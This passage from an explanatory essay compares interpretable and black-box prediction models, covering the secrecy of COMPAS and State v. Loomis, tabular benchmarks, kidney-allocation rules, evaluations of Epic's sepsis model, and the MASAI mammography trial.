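| CORELS rule lists | 66.5% | |
| Age and previous convictions | | 67% |
| One layperson, on average | | 62% |
| Majority vote of 20 laypeople | | 67% |

CORELS's half-point lead means little, because each method's accuracy varied by about two points from round to round. All of the methods were right only about two-thirds of the time, compared with about 54 percent for a model that predicted "no" for everyone.

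In its *Official Response to Science Advances*, equivant suggests that Dressel and Farid probably built and tested their two-factor model on the same sample, and points out that they had no external validation. The concern about validation partly applies to CORELS too. Its test defendants played no part in building the lists, but they came from the same county as the training data. COMPAS, by contrast, had to make its predictions before anyone knew the outcomes. Testing the short models in another state would make the comparison fairer. The company also sees the near-tie as favorable to COMPAS, because it adds to evidence that COMPAS reaches an AUC of 0.70, which it calls the accepted standard for such tools.

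Barenstein (2019), in *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, found that ProPublica made an important error in building its two-year data sets, which left too many reoffenders in them. The true share with a new charge is therefore below 46 percent, and predicting "no" for everyone would be more accurate than the figure above suggests. Bao, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *It's COMPASlicated*, caution against using the data as a standard test of algorithms. Still, these comparisons give no sign that the secret formula or the long questionnaire makes COMPAS more accurate. Judging whether short models are as accurate elsewhere requires evidence from many more data sets.

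### One wrong entry

Long forms give staff more chances to make mistakes. If staff get 1 entry in 100 wrong and errors are independent, about 73 percent of 130-entry forms will contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130 ≈ 0.73).

That calculation covers the whole questionnaire, and equivant objects that most of it has nothing to do with risk. It says that the risk assessment has only six inputs, and that most of the other items identify needs such as drug treatment. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, accept that the violence score uses at most 26 of the 137 items. At the same error rate, the number of entries makes a large difference:

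| Tool | Entries | Forms with at least one mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Three-rule list | 3 | 3% |
| Public Safety Assessment (a published score) | 9 | 9% |
| COMPAS violence score | 26 | 23% |
| COMPAS questionnaire | 130 | 73% |

The table makes the short tools look slightly better than they are, because each entry has more effect on their results. Recording four prior offences instead of three reverses the prediction for the 40-year-old woman, whereas one wrong answer among 26 might barely change a COMPAS score.

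A secret formula makes mistakes harder to challenge. Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner in New York, was denied parole after a wrong entry on his COMPAS form gave him an incorrect score. He noticed the error only afterwards. In *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018) explain that he could show the entry was wrong, but without the formula he could not show that it had changed his score. With the three-rule list, he could have corrected the entry and worked out the new prediction in seconds.

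A published score can still be wrong if someone mistypes its inputs. In California, someone entered a defendant's criminal history incorrectly into a simple scoring system, a court released him before trial, and he murdered a bystander. Anyone with his record could later repeat the calculation and find the error. Rudin and colleagues could not repeat the COMPAS calculation for several Broward defendants who had long or serious records but the lowest possible score. One man's history included cocaine trafficking and aggravated battery of a pregnant woman. His score might reflect a typing error, missing records or something in the formula, and only the company or an agency with access to the formula could identify the cause.

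### Guessing at the formula

Secrecy also confused the public argument about COMPAS. *Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016), a ProPublica investigation, reported that the score was biased against black defendants. Part of the evidence was a statistical model of the scores, in which black defendants scored higher than white defendants even after accounting for age, sex and criminal history. The reporters did not know how COMPAS used those facts, so they had to choose a form for the model.

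Rudin and colleagues argue that ProPublica wrongly assumed that each extra year of age lowers the score by the same amount. Black defendants in Broward County were younger on average, so an error in the age effect could look like an effect of race. To test the assumption, Rudin's team plotted scores against age. In the published equation, only age and age at first arrest can lower a score. The lowest score at each age should therefore belong to someone with no earlier arrests or other risk factors, and if the effect of age is constant, those lowest scores should lie on a straight line. Instead, they lay on a curve. An extra year lowered the raw general score by about 0.056 up to the age of 33, but by only 0.021 after 50. Once the team had subtracted this curve, adding race to their models hardly improved their predictions of the rest of the score. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most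 weakly on race after accounting for age and criminal history, but stressed that outsiders cannot confirm this. *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, a separate rebuttal, also attributes ProPublica's conclusion to faulty statistics.

The company replied that the equation in its guide was "clearly informal" and that practitioners did not need to know how it transformed the variables, which suggests that Rudin's team was right about the curve. The company also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas the team had counted charges. When the team switched to arrests, it found a somewhat clearer link with criminal history, so it too had been working from a wrong guess. Researchers could find the flaws in ProPublica's analysis because ProPublica had published its data and code.

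The three-rule list uses only age, sex and prior offences. Like COMPAS, it wrongly predicts new charges for black defendants more often than for white ones. Angelino and colleagues could point to a likely reason from these inputs. Black defendants in the data were younger and had an average of 4.4 past crimes, compared with 2.6 for white defendants. People can still disagree about whether using this information is fair without having to reconstruct what the model uses.

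### State v. Loomis

The leading court case on COMPAS came from Wisconsin. Eric Loomis had pleaded guilty to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. The report prepared for his sentencing included COMPAS scores that put him at high risk of reoffending, and the judge cited them in sending him to prison. Loomis argued that this violated his right to due process because the company would not reveal how it weighed the factors, so he could not challenge the score's scientific validity. He also objected to the use of gender in the calculation.

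The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis 7–0 in July 2016, as the Wisconsin State Public Defender's *SCOW upholds use of COMPAS at sentencing* (2016) reports. The court did not order the company to disclose the formula. It reasoned that Loomis could see his scores and check the answers and criminal records behind them, even though he could not examine the calculation. The sentencing judge had also explained that independent factors supported the decision, so the score had not determined it.

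The court did limit how judges may use COMPAS. A judge may use the score to help decide, for example, whether an offender can stay safely in the community, but it cannot be the deciding factor. Every sentencing report that includes COMPAS must also include a warning that the company has cited trade secrecy in refusing to disclose how it weighs the factors.

The reasoning wrongly assumes that checking the inputs is enough. Rodríguez knew which entry was wrong and still could not show that it mattered. The warning doesn't solve the judge's problem either. The law professor Brandon Garrett, whom Rudin and colleagues quote, observes that the judge understands the calculation no better than the defence does. A judge who doesn't know how many points a defendant received for his age or record cannot sensibly adjust the score for a new job or a treatment programme. COMPAS also leaves out the seriousness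 of the current charge. One Broward defendant accused of kidnapping, with no earlier crimes, got the lowest score. Judges are supposed to allow for the charge themselves, but Rudin suspects that many don't know the score excludes it.

Courts have not always let companies keep their code secret as a trade secret. In *United States v. Ellis*, a court ordered Cybergenetics to give the defence the code of its DNA analysis program, because the company's commercial interest did not override the defendant's rights.

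### The company's defence and current use

In reply to Rudin's team, the company's researchers said that every agency using its tools has full access to the variables, the logic and the scoring. If so, those agencies could check a disputed COMPAS score. But Loomis and Rodríguez, as individuals, had no right to that access.

The company can also argue that nobody would pay for years of research on a formula that competitors could copy. Rudin and colleagues grant that protecting such an investment seems reasonable, but they answer that academics will build equally accurate models without charging for them, so courts do not need to buy a secret model to get good predictions. According to their paper, the company was trying to patent its model by 2020, which would protect the model while making it public.

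Another defence of COMPAS is that, without a score, judges would rely on their own impressions, which are also hard to inspect. *Validation of the COMPAS at the Bernalillo County Metropolitan Detention Center* (Severson, 2026) cites research finding that risk tools are on the whole more accurate and less biased than unstructured professional judgement. This is a good reason to use some risk tool, but it applies equally to one whose workings are published.

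Hundreds of American jurisdictions use COMPAS, according to Severson's draft report of January 2026, and its weights are still secret. Severson tested it without the weights by comparing its classifications with people's later behavior in a New Mexico jail, which uses COMPAS to decide how securely to house them. Across 40,170 stays, its three security levels predicted rule-breaking with an AUC of only 0.585, although a finer scale would probably have done better. After he allowed for time in custody, people in medium security broke the rules at almost the same rate as those in minimum security (240 and 235 infractions per 1,000 people a month). These results are useful to the jail's managers, but they would not help a prisoner find out why COMPAS had put him in medium security.

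Michigan is trying a different system for its prisons, built with the nonprofit Recidiviz. The state scheduled a pilot at selected men's facilities to begin on December 1, 2026. Officials expect the system to predict violence about 30 percent more accurately, but as Cartwright (2026) notes in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, they did not explain in their announcement how they calculated that figure.

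## How much accuracy interpretable models give up

On the pneumonia and Broward County records, an interpretable model predicted about as well as a black-box model. But these are only two data sets, and someone could find two others where the interpretable model did much worse. Fairer comparisons, across dozens of tabular data sets, show little or no loss of accuracy on many of them and a large loss on a few.

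### What the large comparisons measured

In *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024) compared seven kinds of GAM with seven commonly used machine learning models on 20 tabular data sets. They searched widely for each model's best settings, which took 68,500 runs. They concluded that tabular data shows "no strict trade-off" between accuracy and interpretability. An interpretable model is therefore not necessarily less accurate, though it could be on a particular data set.

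Goethals, Martens and Evgeniou report in *The Non-linear Nature of the Cost of Comprehensibility* (2022) that black-box models were more accurate than interpretable models on 69 percent of 90 classification data sets. The difference was usually small, but very large on a few data sets.

*A Comparative Analysis of Interpretable Machine Learning Methods* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026), the biggest recent study, tested twelve interpretable methods on 216 data sets, 137 with a numerical outcome and 79 with a yes-or-no outcome. The paper gives the number of methods as sixteen because four are counted twice, once for each type of outcome. The study included no black-box models, so its results can help people choose among interpretable models but don't show how much accuracy they give up by using one. Explainable boosting machines (EBMs) were consistently strong at predicting numbers, while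 most of the methods performed similarly on yes-or-no outcomes.

### Wins and margins

The EBM also appears on TabArena, a public leaderboard that ranks it alongside black boxes. To build it, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 data sets from earlier benchmarks and kept 51, rejecting duplicates, artificial data and tables not meant for prediction. They tested 16 types of model on those 51. The top one, a neural network called RealMLP, had a rating of 1569, and the EBM had 1292.

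These are Elo ratings, a system devised for chess. Every pair of models plays one match per data set, and the more accurate model wins. The gap between two ratings gives the share of matches that the higher-rated model should win:

expected share of wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−gap / 400))

A gap of 400 Elo points means the higher-rated model is expected to win about 91 percent of matches against the other, and the 277-point gap between RealMLP and the EBM means about 83 percent. The size of each win does not affect the ratings. A model with an AUC of 0.801 on every data set would win every match against one with 0.800 and finish far ahead.

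Erickson and colleagues therefore also report "improvability", which is how much lower the best model's error on a data set is than a given model's, as a percentage of the given model's error. evaluma's *Distance from the Best*, the manual of a benchmarking tool, explains that Elo measures how often a model wins, while improvability measures how far it is from the best. For yes-or-no outcomes, the error is 1 minus the AUC. The EBM's average improvability was 14.4 percent, compared with 6.4 percent for RealMLP, which was also not the best on every data set. If a model had an AUC of 0.80 and an improvability of 14.4 percent, the best model's AUC would be about 0.83.

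That average covers very different cases. The table gives AUCs for five data sets on credit and health, and for one on whether drivers accept a shop's coupon.

| Data set | Records | Logistic regression | EBM | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give Me Some Credit (loans) | 150,000 | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| Credit card default | 30,000 | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.788 |
| Home equity credit | 10,459 | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
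| German credit | 1,000 | 0.780 | 0.787 | 0.796 |
| Diabetes | 768 | 0.831 | 0.840 | 0.844 |
| Coupons for drivers | 12,684 | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.852 |

On the three large credit tables, the EBM came within 0.004 of the best model. The gaps on German credit and diabetes could be due to chance, since results there varied by about 0.02 between random splits of the data. The coupon gap is real and large. A driver's answer probably depends on combinations of the type of coupon, the time of day and who is in the car, which a sum of curves represents poorly. (The EBM in the table averages several tuned EBMs, which makes it harder to read than one. With its default settings it scored within 0.005 of these figures.)

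The EBM does not always do so well on medical data. One dataset contains 1,014 records of pregnant women, sorted into three levels of risk. The EBM's log loss, which penalises a model for giving a low probability to the correct answer, was 0.557, compared with 0.405 for the best model. The EBM also did badly on some physical measurements. When the models predicted the noise made by aircraft wing sections, the best model's typical error was 45 percent lower than the EBM's.

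Newer models have since overtaken the EBM, but it has not fallen far behind the older ones. Codesota's *Tabular Machine Learning*, a third-party copy of the leaderboard from June 10, 2026, lists it in 16th place with a rating of 1272. LightGBM, a popular ensemble of trees, is rated about 160 points higher and would therefore win about seven in ten matches against it.

### What a gap in AUC means for a thousand people

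*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (Selbæk and Hammer, 2026) reports a larger gap than those on the credit tables. Across eight data sets with yes-or-no outcomes, four types of black box had an average AUC of 0.917, compared with 0.900 for a GAM without pairwise terms and 0.883 for a linear model. Selbæk and Hammer attribute the GAM's shortfall to interactions between inputs, so an EBM with pairwise terms might recover some of it. But the black-box figure is an average over all four types, and picking the best one for each data set would widen the gap. Only three of the eight data sets are medical, and others concern wine and spam.

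The 0.017 difference means that out of 1,000 pairs, each with one positive and one negative case, the black boxes ranked about 17 more correctly. It does not mean that the interpretable models would make 17 more wrong decisions per 1,000, because the number of wrong decisions also depends on how common the outcome is and how many false alarms are acceptable.

Suppose 100 patients in 1,000 will deteriorate, and a hospital can afford to flag 90 of the other 900 by mistake. If each group's scores follow a bell curve and the two curves have the same width, the AUC determines how many of the 100 the hospital catches:

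| AUCs compared | Caught with the weaker model | Caught with the stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.865 and 0.867 (as on the loans data) | 61.0 | 61.5 |
| 0.900 and 0.917 (Selbæk and Hammer) | 70 | 75 |
| 0.807 and 0.852 (as on the coupon data) | 48 | 58 |

Real scores rarely follow such neat curves, but the scale is about right. With a gap of 0.002, the less accurate model misclassifies one more patient in every 2,000, a difference a hospital would struggle to measure. With a gap of 0.017, it misclassifies five more in every 1,000, and if those patients die, that is a serious harm to accept for a model doctors can read. The hospital would have to weigh that harm against others that the AUC does not capture, such as the danger to asthmatics sent home.

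### Why a simple model is often among the best

Breiman, whose 2001 essay set accuracy against simplicity, also described the fact that Rudin now uses to argue that the two are compatible. With 30 inputs, he pointed out, there are about 140,000 ways to choose five for an equation, and many of the resulting equations usually fit almost equally well. He called this the Rashomon effect, after a Japanese film in which witnesses tell different stories about the same events. The Rashomon set contains all the models of a given kind whose error is within a small margin of the best:

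R(θ) = { f in F : L(f) ≤ L(f*) + θ }

F is the family of models being considered, for example all decision trees up to a certain size. L(f) is the error of model f on the data, f* is the model in F with the lowest error, and θ is how far above that error a model in the set can be. If the best tree misclassifies 33 percent of people and θ is 1 percentage point, the set contains every tree in F that misclassifies 34 percent or fewer.

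Rudin argues that when the Rashomon set, the set of models with close to the best accuracy, is large, it probably includes a simple model. Suppose one model in 10,000 is simple enough to read. If simple models are as common among accurate models as among the rest, a Rashomon set of 100,000 models would contain about ten readable ones, while a set of 100 would probably contain none.

*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023), by Semenova, Chen, Parr and Rudin, explains why the set should be large when outcomes are noisy, that is, when they depend partly on things the data does not record. The argument goes as follows:

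1. Two defendants with identical records may behave differently, because one finds a job and the other does not. No model can predict both correctly from their records.
2. A very flexible model fits these accidents in the training data and then does worse on new people.
3. Developers notice this in testing and switch to a smaller family of less flexible models.
4. In a smaller family, near-best models make up a larger share of the total, so a simple one is more likely to be among them.

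The results so far mostly fit this explanation. In Broward County, every method was right only about two-thirds of the time, whether it used two facts or a long questionnaire. On the loans data, very different kinds of model finished within 0.002 of each other, which Rudin's group treats as a sign of a large Rashomon set. The wing-section results also fit, because a wind tunnel gives nearly the same reading each time, so a more complicated model can keep improving.

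However, the argument holds only if simple models are spread throughout the family, so that most complicated models have a simple one that behaves similarly. The inputs must also mean something individually, as age and blood pressure do, and someone has to carry out the difficult search for the simple model. Even then, the argument shows only that a good simple model is likely to exist, and the coupon data shows that a family as flexible as the EBM can still miss it.

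For images and free text, the conditions usually fail. A photograph of a cat has little noise in its label, and a single pixel means nothing by itself. Many neural networks may recognise the cat equally well, so the Rashomon set can be huge without containing any model short enough to read. Breiman's results fit this too, since his random forest beat a single tree by far more on printed letters than on diabetes records. (A later section covers accuracy on medical images.)

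### Models trained on other people's tables

Tabular foundation models challenge the argument more strongly because they compete on the kind of data where it is supposed to hold. They are neural networks trained in advance on a very large number of other tables, many of them artificial. A hospital using one, such as TabPFN, enters its past patients' records and outcomes along with a new patient's record, and the network immediately returns a prediction. It does not build a separate model of the hospital's patients, so there are no curves or rules for a doctor to read.

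In the 2025 TabArena tests, the second version of TabPFN clearly led on the 33 data sets small enough for it (up to 10,000 training records). Newer versions and competing models have since moved further ahead. Kalelioğlu's *Tabular Models Benchmark* (updated October 2026) compared 13 models on 19 data sets. The top four, LimiX-2, Kumo-Tabular, TabPFN-3.5 and TabFM, were all foundation models. LimiX-2 scored 830 Elo points above LightGBM, which implies it would beat LightGBM in 99 of 100 matches.

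If a new model has a much lower error than any earlier one, the margin θ is measured from that lower error, and simple models that used to qualify may drop out of the Rashomon set. In the 2025 results, this had barely happened on the credit tables. TabICL, another foundation model, had an AUC of 0.788 on credit card defaults, compared with 0.784 for the EBM, and 0.866 on the loans data, compared with 0.865. But on the records of pregnant women, the model with the much lower log loss was also a foundation model. Kalelioğlu's 13 models did not include an EBM, and the Elo ratings do not show whether LimiX-2 wins by 0.001 or by 0.05. Until someone publishes those margins on health and credit data, the 2025 figures are the best guide, and they may understate the gap.

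The foundation models' lead also depends on the test. *Beyond IID* (2026) compared three of them with eight older types of model on 142 data sets. The foundation models dominated on small tables and stayed competitive up to about 100,000 records, but tree ensembles and other neural networks beat them on larger tables and on "grouped" data. A grouped test puts all the records from one source, such as a hospital or a country, in either the training data or the test data. This resembles external validation and matches the situation of a hospital that buys a model built elsewhere. Some of the researchers work for Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN, and had no commercial reason to publicise these weaknesses, which makes the finding more credible. They did not test an EBM either, so its accuracy on grouped data is unknown.

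Foundation models could help developers find good simple models. According to Selbæk and Hammer, training a readable model to imitate a black box is established practice. If a GAM trained to imitate TabPFN predicted outcomes as well as TabPFN does, a hospital could use the GAM instead.

### Donated kidneys: rules for most, a black box for the rest

Developers can also divide the cases between the two kinds of model. *When Should AI Decide, Defer, and Deviate* (Pollack, Daillak and colleagues, 2026) tests this on American records of deceased-donor kidneys. In 2023, nearly 30 percent of recovered kidneys never reached a patient. Staff offer each kidney to compatible patients in a fixed order of priority, and it deteriorates while they look for someone to accept it. They can skip the order to place a kidney quickly, but this is unfair to the patients they pass over. The models predict whether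 someone will accept a kidney within the first 100 offers, so that staff can expedite the ones likely to go to waste.

If p is the chance of acceptance within 100 offers, the two options have these expected costs:

cost of keeping to the order = 1 − p
cost of expediting = β × p

Pollack and colleagues assign a penalty of 1 to keeping to the order when nobody accepts in time, and a penalty of β to expediting when someone would have accepted. The expected penalties are equal when the chance of acceptance, p, is 1 / (1 + β). The researchers set β at 0.5, which makes a possibly wasted kidney twice as bad as an unnecessary departure from the order. The threshold is then two-thirds, and staff should expedite any kidney with a lower chance of acceptance.

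The interpretable part consists of a decision tree and a separate set of 80 rules extracted from a random forest. For each rule, the researchers calculated a 99 percent confidence interval for the share of matching kidneys that were accepted in time. A rule makes a recommendation only if its whole interval is above or below two-thirds. One rule covers kidneys with a very poor quality score, scarring in more than 20 percent of their filtering units, and damaged blood vessels. Its interval runs from 3 to 7 percent, so it recommends expediting. Another covers kidneys with good scores but some scarring between the filtering units. Its interval runs from 49 to 71 percent, so it makes no recommendation.

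When the tree and the rule set disagreed or neither gave a prediction, XGBoost, a black box made of many trees, made the prediction instead. In practice, a human expert could do this. The researchers tested the system on 21,574 kidneys and also ran XGBoost alone on all of them. The last column of the table is calculated from their rounded figures.

| How the system decided | Kidneys | System correct | XGBoost alone correct | Extra errors by the system |
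|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree and rule set agreed | 17,121 | 84.9% | 85.3% | about 70 |
| Only the tree decided | 1,689 | 56.5% | 65.8% | about 155 |
| Only the rule set decided | 1,371 | 60.6% | 65.3% | about 65 |
| XGBoost decided | 1,393 | 70.4% | 70.4% | 0 |
| **All kidneys** | 21,574 | 80.2% | 81.5% | about 290 |

Readable rules decided 93.5 percent of the cases, and the system made about 13 more errors per 1,000 kidneys than XGBoost alone. Where the tree and the rule set agreed, they were almost as accurate as XGBoost. About three-quarters of the extra errors came from the 14.2 percent of kidneys that only the tree or only the rule set could decide. If the system had also passed those kidneys to XGBoost, it would have been right 81.2 percent of the time, with about 3 more errors per 1,000 than XGBoost alone, and rules would still have decided 79 percent of the cases.

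The very low accuracy in the middle rows is partly a result of the threshold. One tree rule has an interval of 50 to 66 percent and recommends expediting. Most of its kidneys may well have been accepted in time without expediting, and each of those counts as an error, even though expediting had the lower expected cost. But XGBoost also had a lower average cost, at 0.131 per kidney compared with 0.143 for the mixed system. Among 2,738 kidneys of reasonable quality that hospitals had discarded, the mixed system flagged 1,920 for faster placement and XGBoost flagged 2,079. Nobody knows how many of the additional 159 would have gone to a patient, since a flagged kidney still has to be accepted.

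In return for those errors, people can check 113 rules instead of thousands of individual predictions. Pollack and colleagues had an AI agent compare the rules with published medical research. It recommended keeping 62, sending 43 to doctors and considering the opposite action for 8. One of the eight expedites kidneys with good quality scores and very high creatinine, a sign of acute injury. Surgeons had often refused such kidneys, but recent studies suggest that selected ones can last as well as others. Like the asthma rule, this one describes past practice accurately but may be a bad guide to future practice. The researchers call the audit exploratory, and clinicians still need to check the agent's judgements. Another of the tree's rules applies only to kidneys recovered up to 2019, so it can never apply to a new one, a flaw that readers can spot without medical research.

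The audit also affects how to interpret the 13 errors per 1,000, because a prediction counts as correct if it matches surgeons' past decisions. Some of XGBoost's advantage may come from predicting mistaken refusals more accurately, which doesn't benefit patients.

### Two proposed mandates

Rudin has proposed banning black boxes only where an interpretable model is equally accurate. She has also suggested a weaker rule that would require any organisation introducing a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Customers and regulators could then judge whether the extra accuracy justified using a black box. The organisation would also have to try interpretable methods seriously, or risk embarrassment if someone else found a better interpretable model.

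The ban would depend heavily on how regulators defined "equally accurate". The EBM trails by 0.002 on the loans data, where 150,000 records are enough to measure a gap that small. It trails by 0.004 on the diabetes data, where 768 records are too few to tell whether the gap is real. Regulators would have to choose a margin, which amounts to choosing θ, and companies would dispute differences as small as a thousandth. The ban would not have applied in the kidney case, because XGBoost was more accurate. The reporting rule would have required the figures in the table above, which Pollack and colleagues published voluntarily.

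A test on past records can also make the wrong model look better. A black box that had learned the asthma error could score slightly higher on the old hospital records than a corrected GAM, and the ban would then not apply to it. Both of Rudin's rules therefore need a test that reflects how people will use the model, such as a clinical trial.

Showing that no good interpretable model exists is also difficult. A company that wants to sell a black box has little reason to search hard for an alternative, and a failed search is only weak evidence that none exists. Even the proof CORELS provides covers only one kind of interpretable model. Under the ban, a regulator or a rival would have to do the searching.

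The most practical objection to interpretable models is the effort of building them. Rudin concedes that this can be considerable, both in computing and in experts' time, but thinks it worthwhile when a bad decision could cost far more. Some models need little computing. In the TabArena tests, an EBM with default settings typically trained in about five seconds per thousand records, and one with carefully tuned settings took about 22 minutes. Experts' time is harder to save. Someone with medical knowledge has to read the curves, ask why asthma appears protective and decide what to do about it, and the readmission model described earlier had more than 4,000 terms. A small hospital may not have anyone to do this. It could buy a model that others had already checked, but its own patient records may contain errors that the others never saw.

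## Opaque models judged by results in sepsis care and breast screening

A hospital with nobody to interpret a model's curves can still judge the model by what happens to its patients. Researchers have tested two commercial systems this way, without needing to understand how either works. A model that warns of sepsis did badly in its first independent test, and a program that helps radiologists look for breast cancer on mammograms did well in a randomised trial.

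### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems supplies electronic record systems to more than half of American hospitals. In 2018 it released a model that recalculated each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes and alerted staff when the score passed a threshold the hospital had chosen. Early treatment saves lives, but doctors often miss the first signs of sepsis because they are vague. Hundreds of hospitals adopted the model before the first independent test appeared in 2021.

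Researchers at the University of Michigan ran that test on 38,455 stays by 27,697 adults at their own hospital, as Fierce Healthcare reported in *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. Epic's documents gave an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers measured 0.63. At the hospital's threshold, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18 percent. It caught 843 of the 2,552 sepsis cases and missed 1,709, and only 12 percent of the flagged stays involved sepsis. Doctors had given most of the 843 patients antibiotics on time anyway. The model identified only 183 patients whose antibiotics were late, about one for every 38 flagged stays.

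Epic counted those 183 patients in the model's favour because doctors might otherwise have missed them. The company also said, in a reply TechTarget published in *Data Questions Sepsis Prediction Models, Predictive Analytics*, that the researchers had skipped the tuning a hospital should do first and had picked a threshold that produced many false alarms. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it would have missed more than the 67 percent of cases the model already missed. It also could not have raised the AUC, which does not depend on the threshold.

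Much of the gap came from differences in what Epic and the Michigan researchers counted as sepsis. Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and it dated the onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that the model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had recognised, at the time they recognised it. His team used a definition closer to the government's and excluded scores produced after a clinician had intervened. He considered Epic's analysis less useful to a hospital but did not call it wrong.

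A second Michigan study, of 77,000 adults, measured how much the score depended on the doctors. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the AUC was 0.87 using scores from the whole stay. It fell to 0.62 using only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 0.53, close to guessing, using only scores from before the first order for a blood culture. A doctor orders a blood culture because she already suspects an infection, so a correct alert 15 minutes later gives her no new information.

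Epic denied that the model was secret, since its customers' administrators could see the full formula and its inputs. The first version was also a fairly simple model, a logistic regression. It was a black box mainly to patients and outside researchers. Its inputs included antibiotics, and *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) lists this among the likely reasons for its poor results. An administrator reading the formula could have asked why a model meant to prompt treatment used antibiotics as a warning sign. But someone had to compare scores with outcomes to find out how badly the model did without such clues.

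### The second version

In 2022 Epic released a new version that uses boosted trees and is much harder to interpret. The company trained it on a standard clinical definition of sepsis and let hospitals retrain it on their own records. Hospitals can still validate a model this complex, because they need only its scores and the patients' outcomes. An editorial published with the 2021 study had warned that validation might become impossible for hospitals as models grew more complex.

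Three groups published evaluations in 2026. Wong and colleagues followed patients in four health systems that had retrained the model. The other two groups ran the model silently, so no clinician saw the scores. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues tested a locally trained copy at Mass General Brigham (*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*), and Tuttle, Maas and colleagues tested the model as supplied at the Tufts Medicine hospitals (*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*).

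| Hospitals | Version | Stays or visits | AUC | Sepsis cases caught | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan, 2018–19 | 1 | 38,455 | 0.63 | 33% | 12% |
| Four health systems | 2, retrained | 227,091 | 0.82–0.92 | 60% | 13–26% |
| Mass General Brigham | 2, retrained | 198,494 | 0.89 | 60% | 20% |
| Tufts Medicine | 2, as supplied | 31,951 | 0.86 | 62% | 14.5% |

The result in the first row is based on a different definition of sepsis, but Wong and colleagues also ran the old version on their own patients, where it reached only 0.65 to 0.84. The new version still did well (0.80 to 0.90) when they counted only scores from before doctors showed any sign of suspecting sepsis. The new version is an improvement, but this does not show that opaque models predict sepsis better than readable ones, because Epic changed the inputs, the training cases and the local tuning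 along with the type of model.

The results also varied a lot between hospitals, so a threshold that works at one may fail at another. To catch 60 percent of cases, Michigan needed a threshold of 14, while Emory Healthcare, in Atlanta, needed 37. At Michigan, 30 percent of the patients with sepsis met the criteria within their first hour, before a blood count had come back, and the model had no reliable score for them. Staff would have had to handle 21 to 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that began within the next 12 hours.

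Even the AUC of 0.86 at Tufts depended on which scores the researchers used. For patients with sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before it began. For everyone else, they took the highest score of the whole stay, and half of those stays lasted under five hours, which left little time for a false alarm. Tuttle and colleagues then checked hour by hour whether each score was followed by sepsis within eight hours. The average AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. When they muted further alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do, the average AUC fell to 0.53. At Mass General Brigham, the locally trained copy reached 0.84 on individual scores over the same eight hours, so the model version and the evaluation method probably both affect the AUC.

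None of these studies measured whether the model saves lives. Dutta and colleagues cite a study that found 44 percent lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced alerts. But it compared patients before and after the change, and a hospital that starts looking harder for sepsis will also diagnose milder cases, which makes survival look better. In Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research*, Epic points to MetroHealth in Cleveland, which sent the alerts to doctors and pharmacists working as a team. MetroHealth ran a randomised trial of whether emergency patients then got antibiotics sooner, and reported better results. Whether a model helps patients may depend on who receives its alerts and whether nurses have learned to ignore them, as well as on its AUC.

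### The MASAI trial

Researchers in Sweden judged their system by patients' outcomes from the start. Two radiologists normally read every mammogram in the Swedish screening programme, and radiologists are in short supply. The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could safely take over some of that work. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women aged 40 to 74 between April 2021 and December 2022, leaving 53,043 in the AI group and 52,872 in the standard group after 19 exclusions.

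The software, Transpara, is a neural network that gives each mammogram a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the mammograms that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The software also marked suspicious spots for the radiologists. A radiologist still looked at every image, so the trial tested the software, the staff and the cutoff for a second reading together, rather than the network alone.

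| | AI-supported | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of all these cancers found at screening) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer correctly cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper, reports that screening found 29 percent more cancers in the AI group, while its radiologists did 44 percent less reading. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women had shown a smaller difference, 6.1 against 5.1 cancers per 1,000 women, which just missed statistical significance.

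Finding more cancers does not always help women, because some tumours grow so slowly that they would never cause harm, and a woman diagnosed with one has unnecessary surgery. The main outcome was therefore interval cancers, which Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, define as cancers that screening missed and that doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. If the extra tumours found by the software had all been harmless, the number of interval cancers would have stayed the same.

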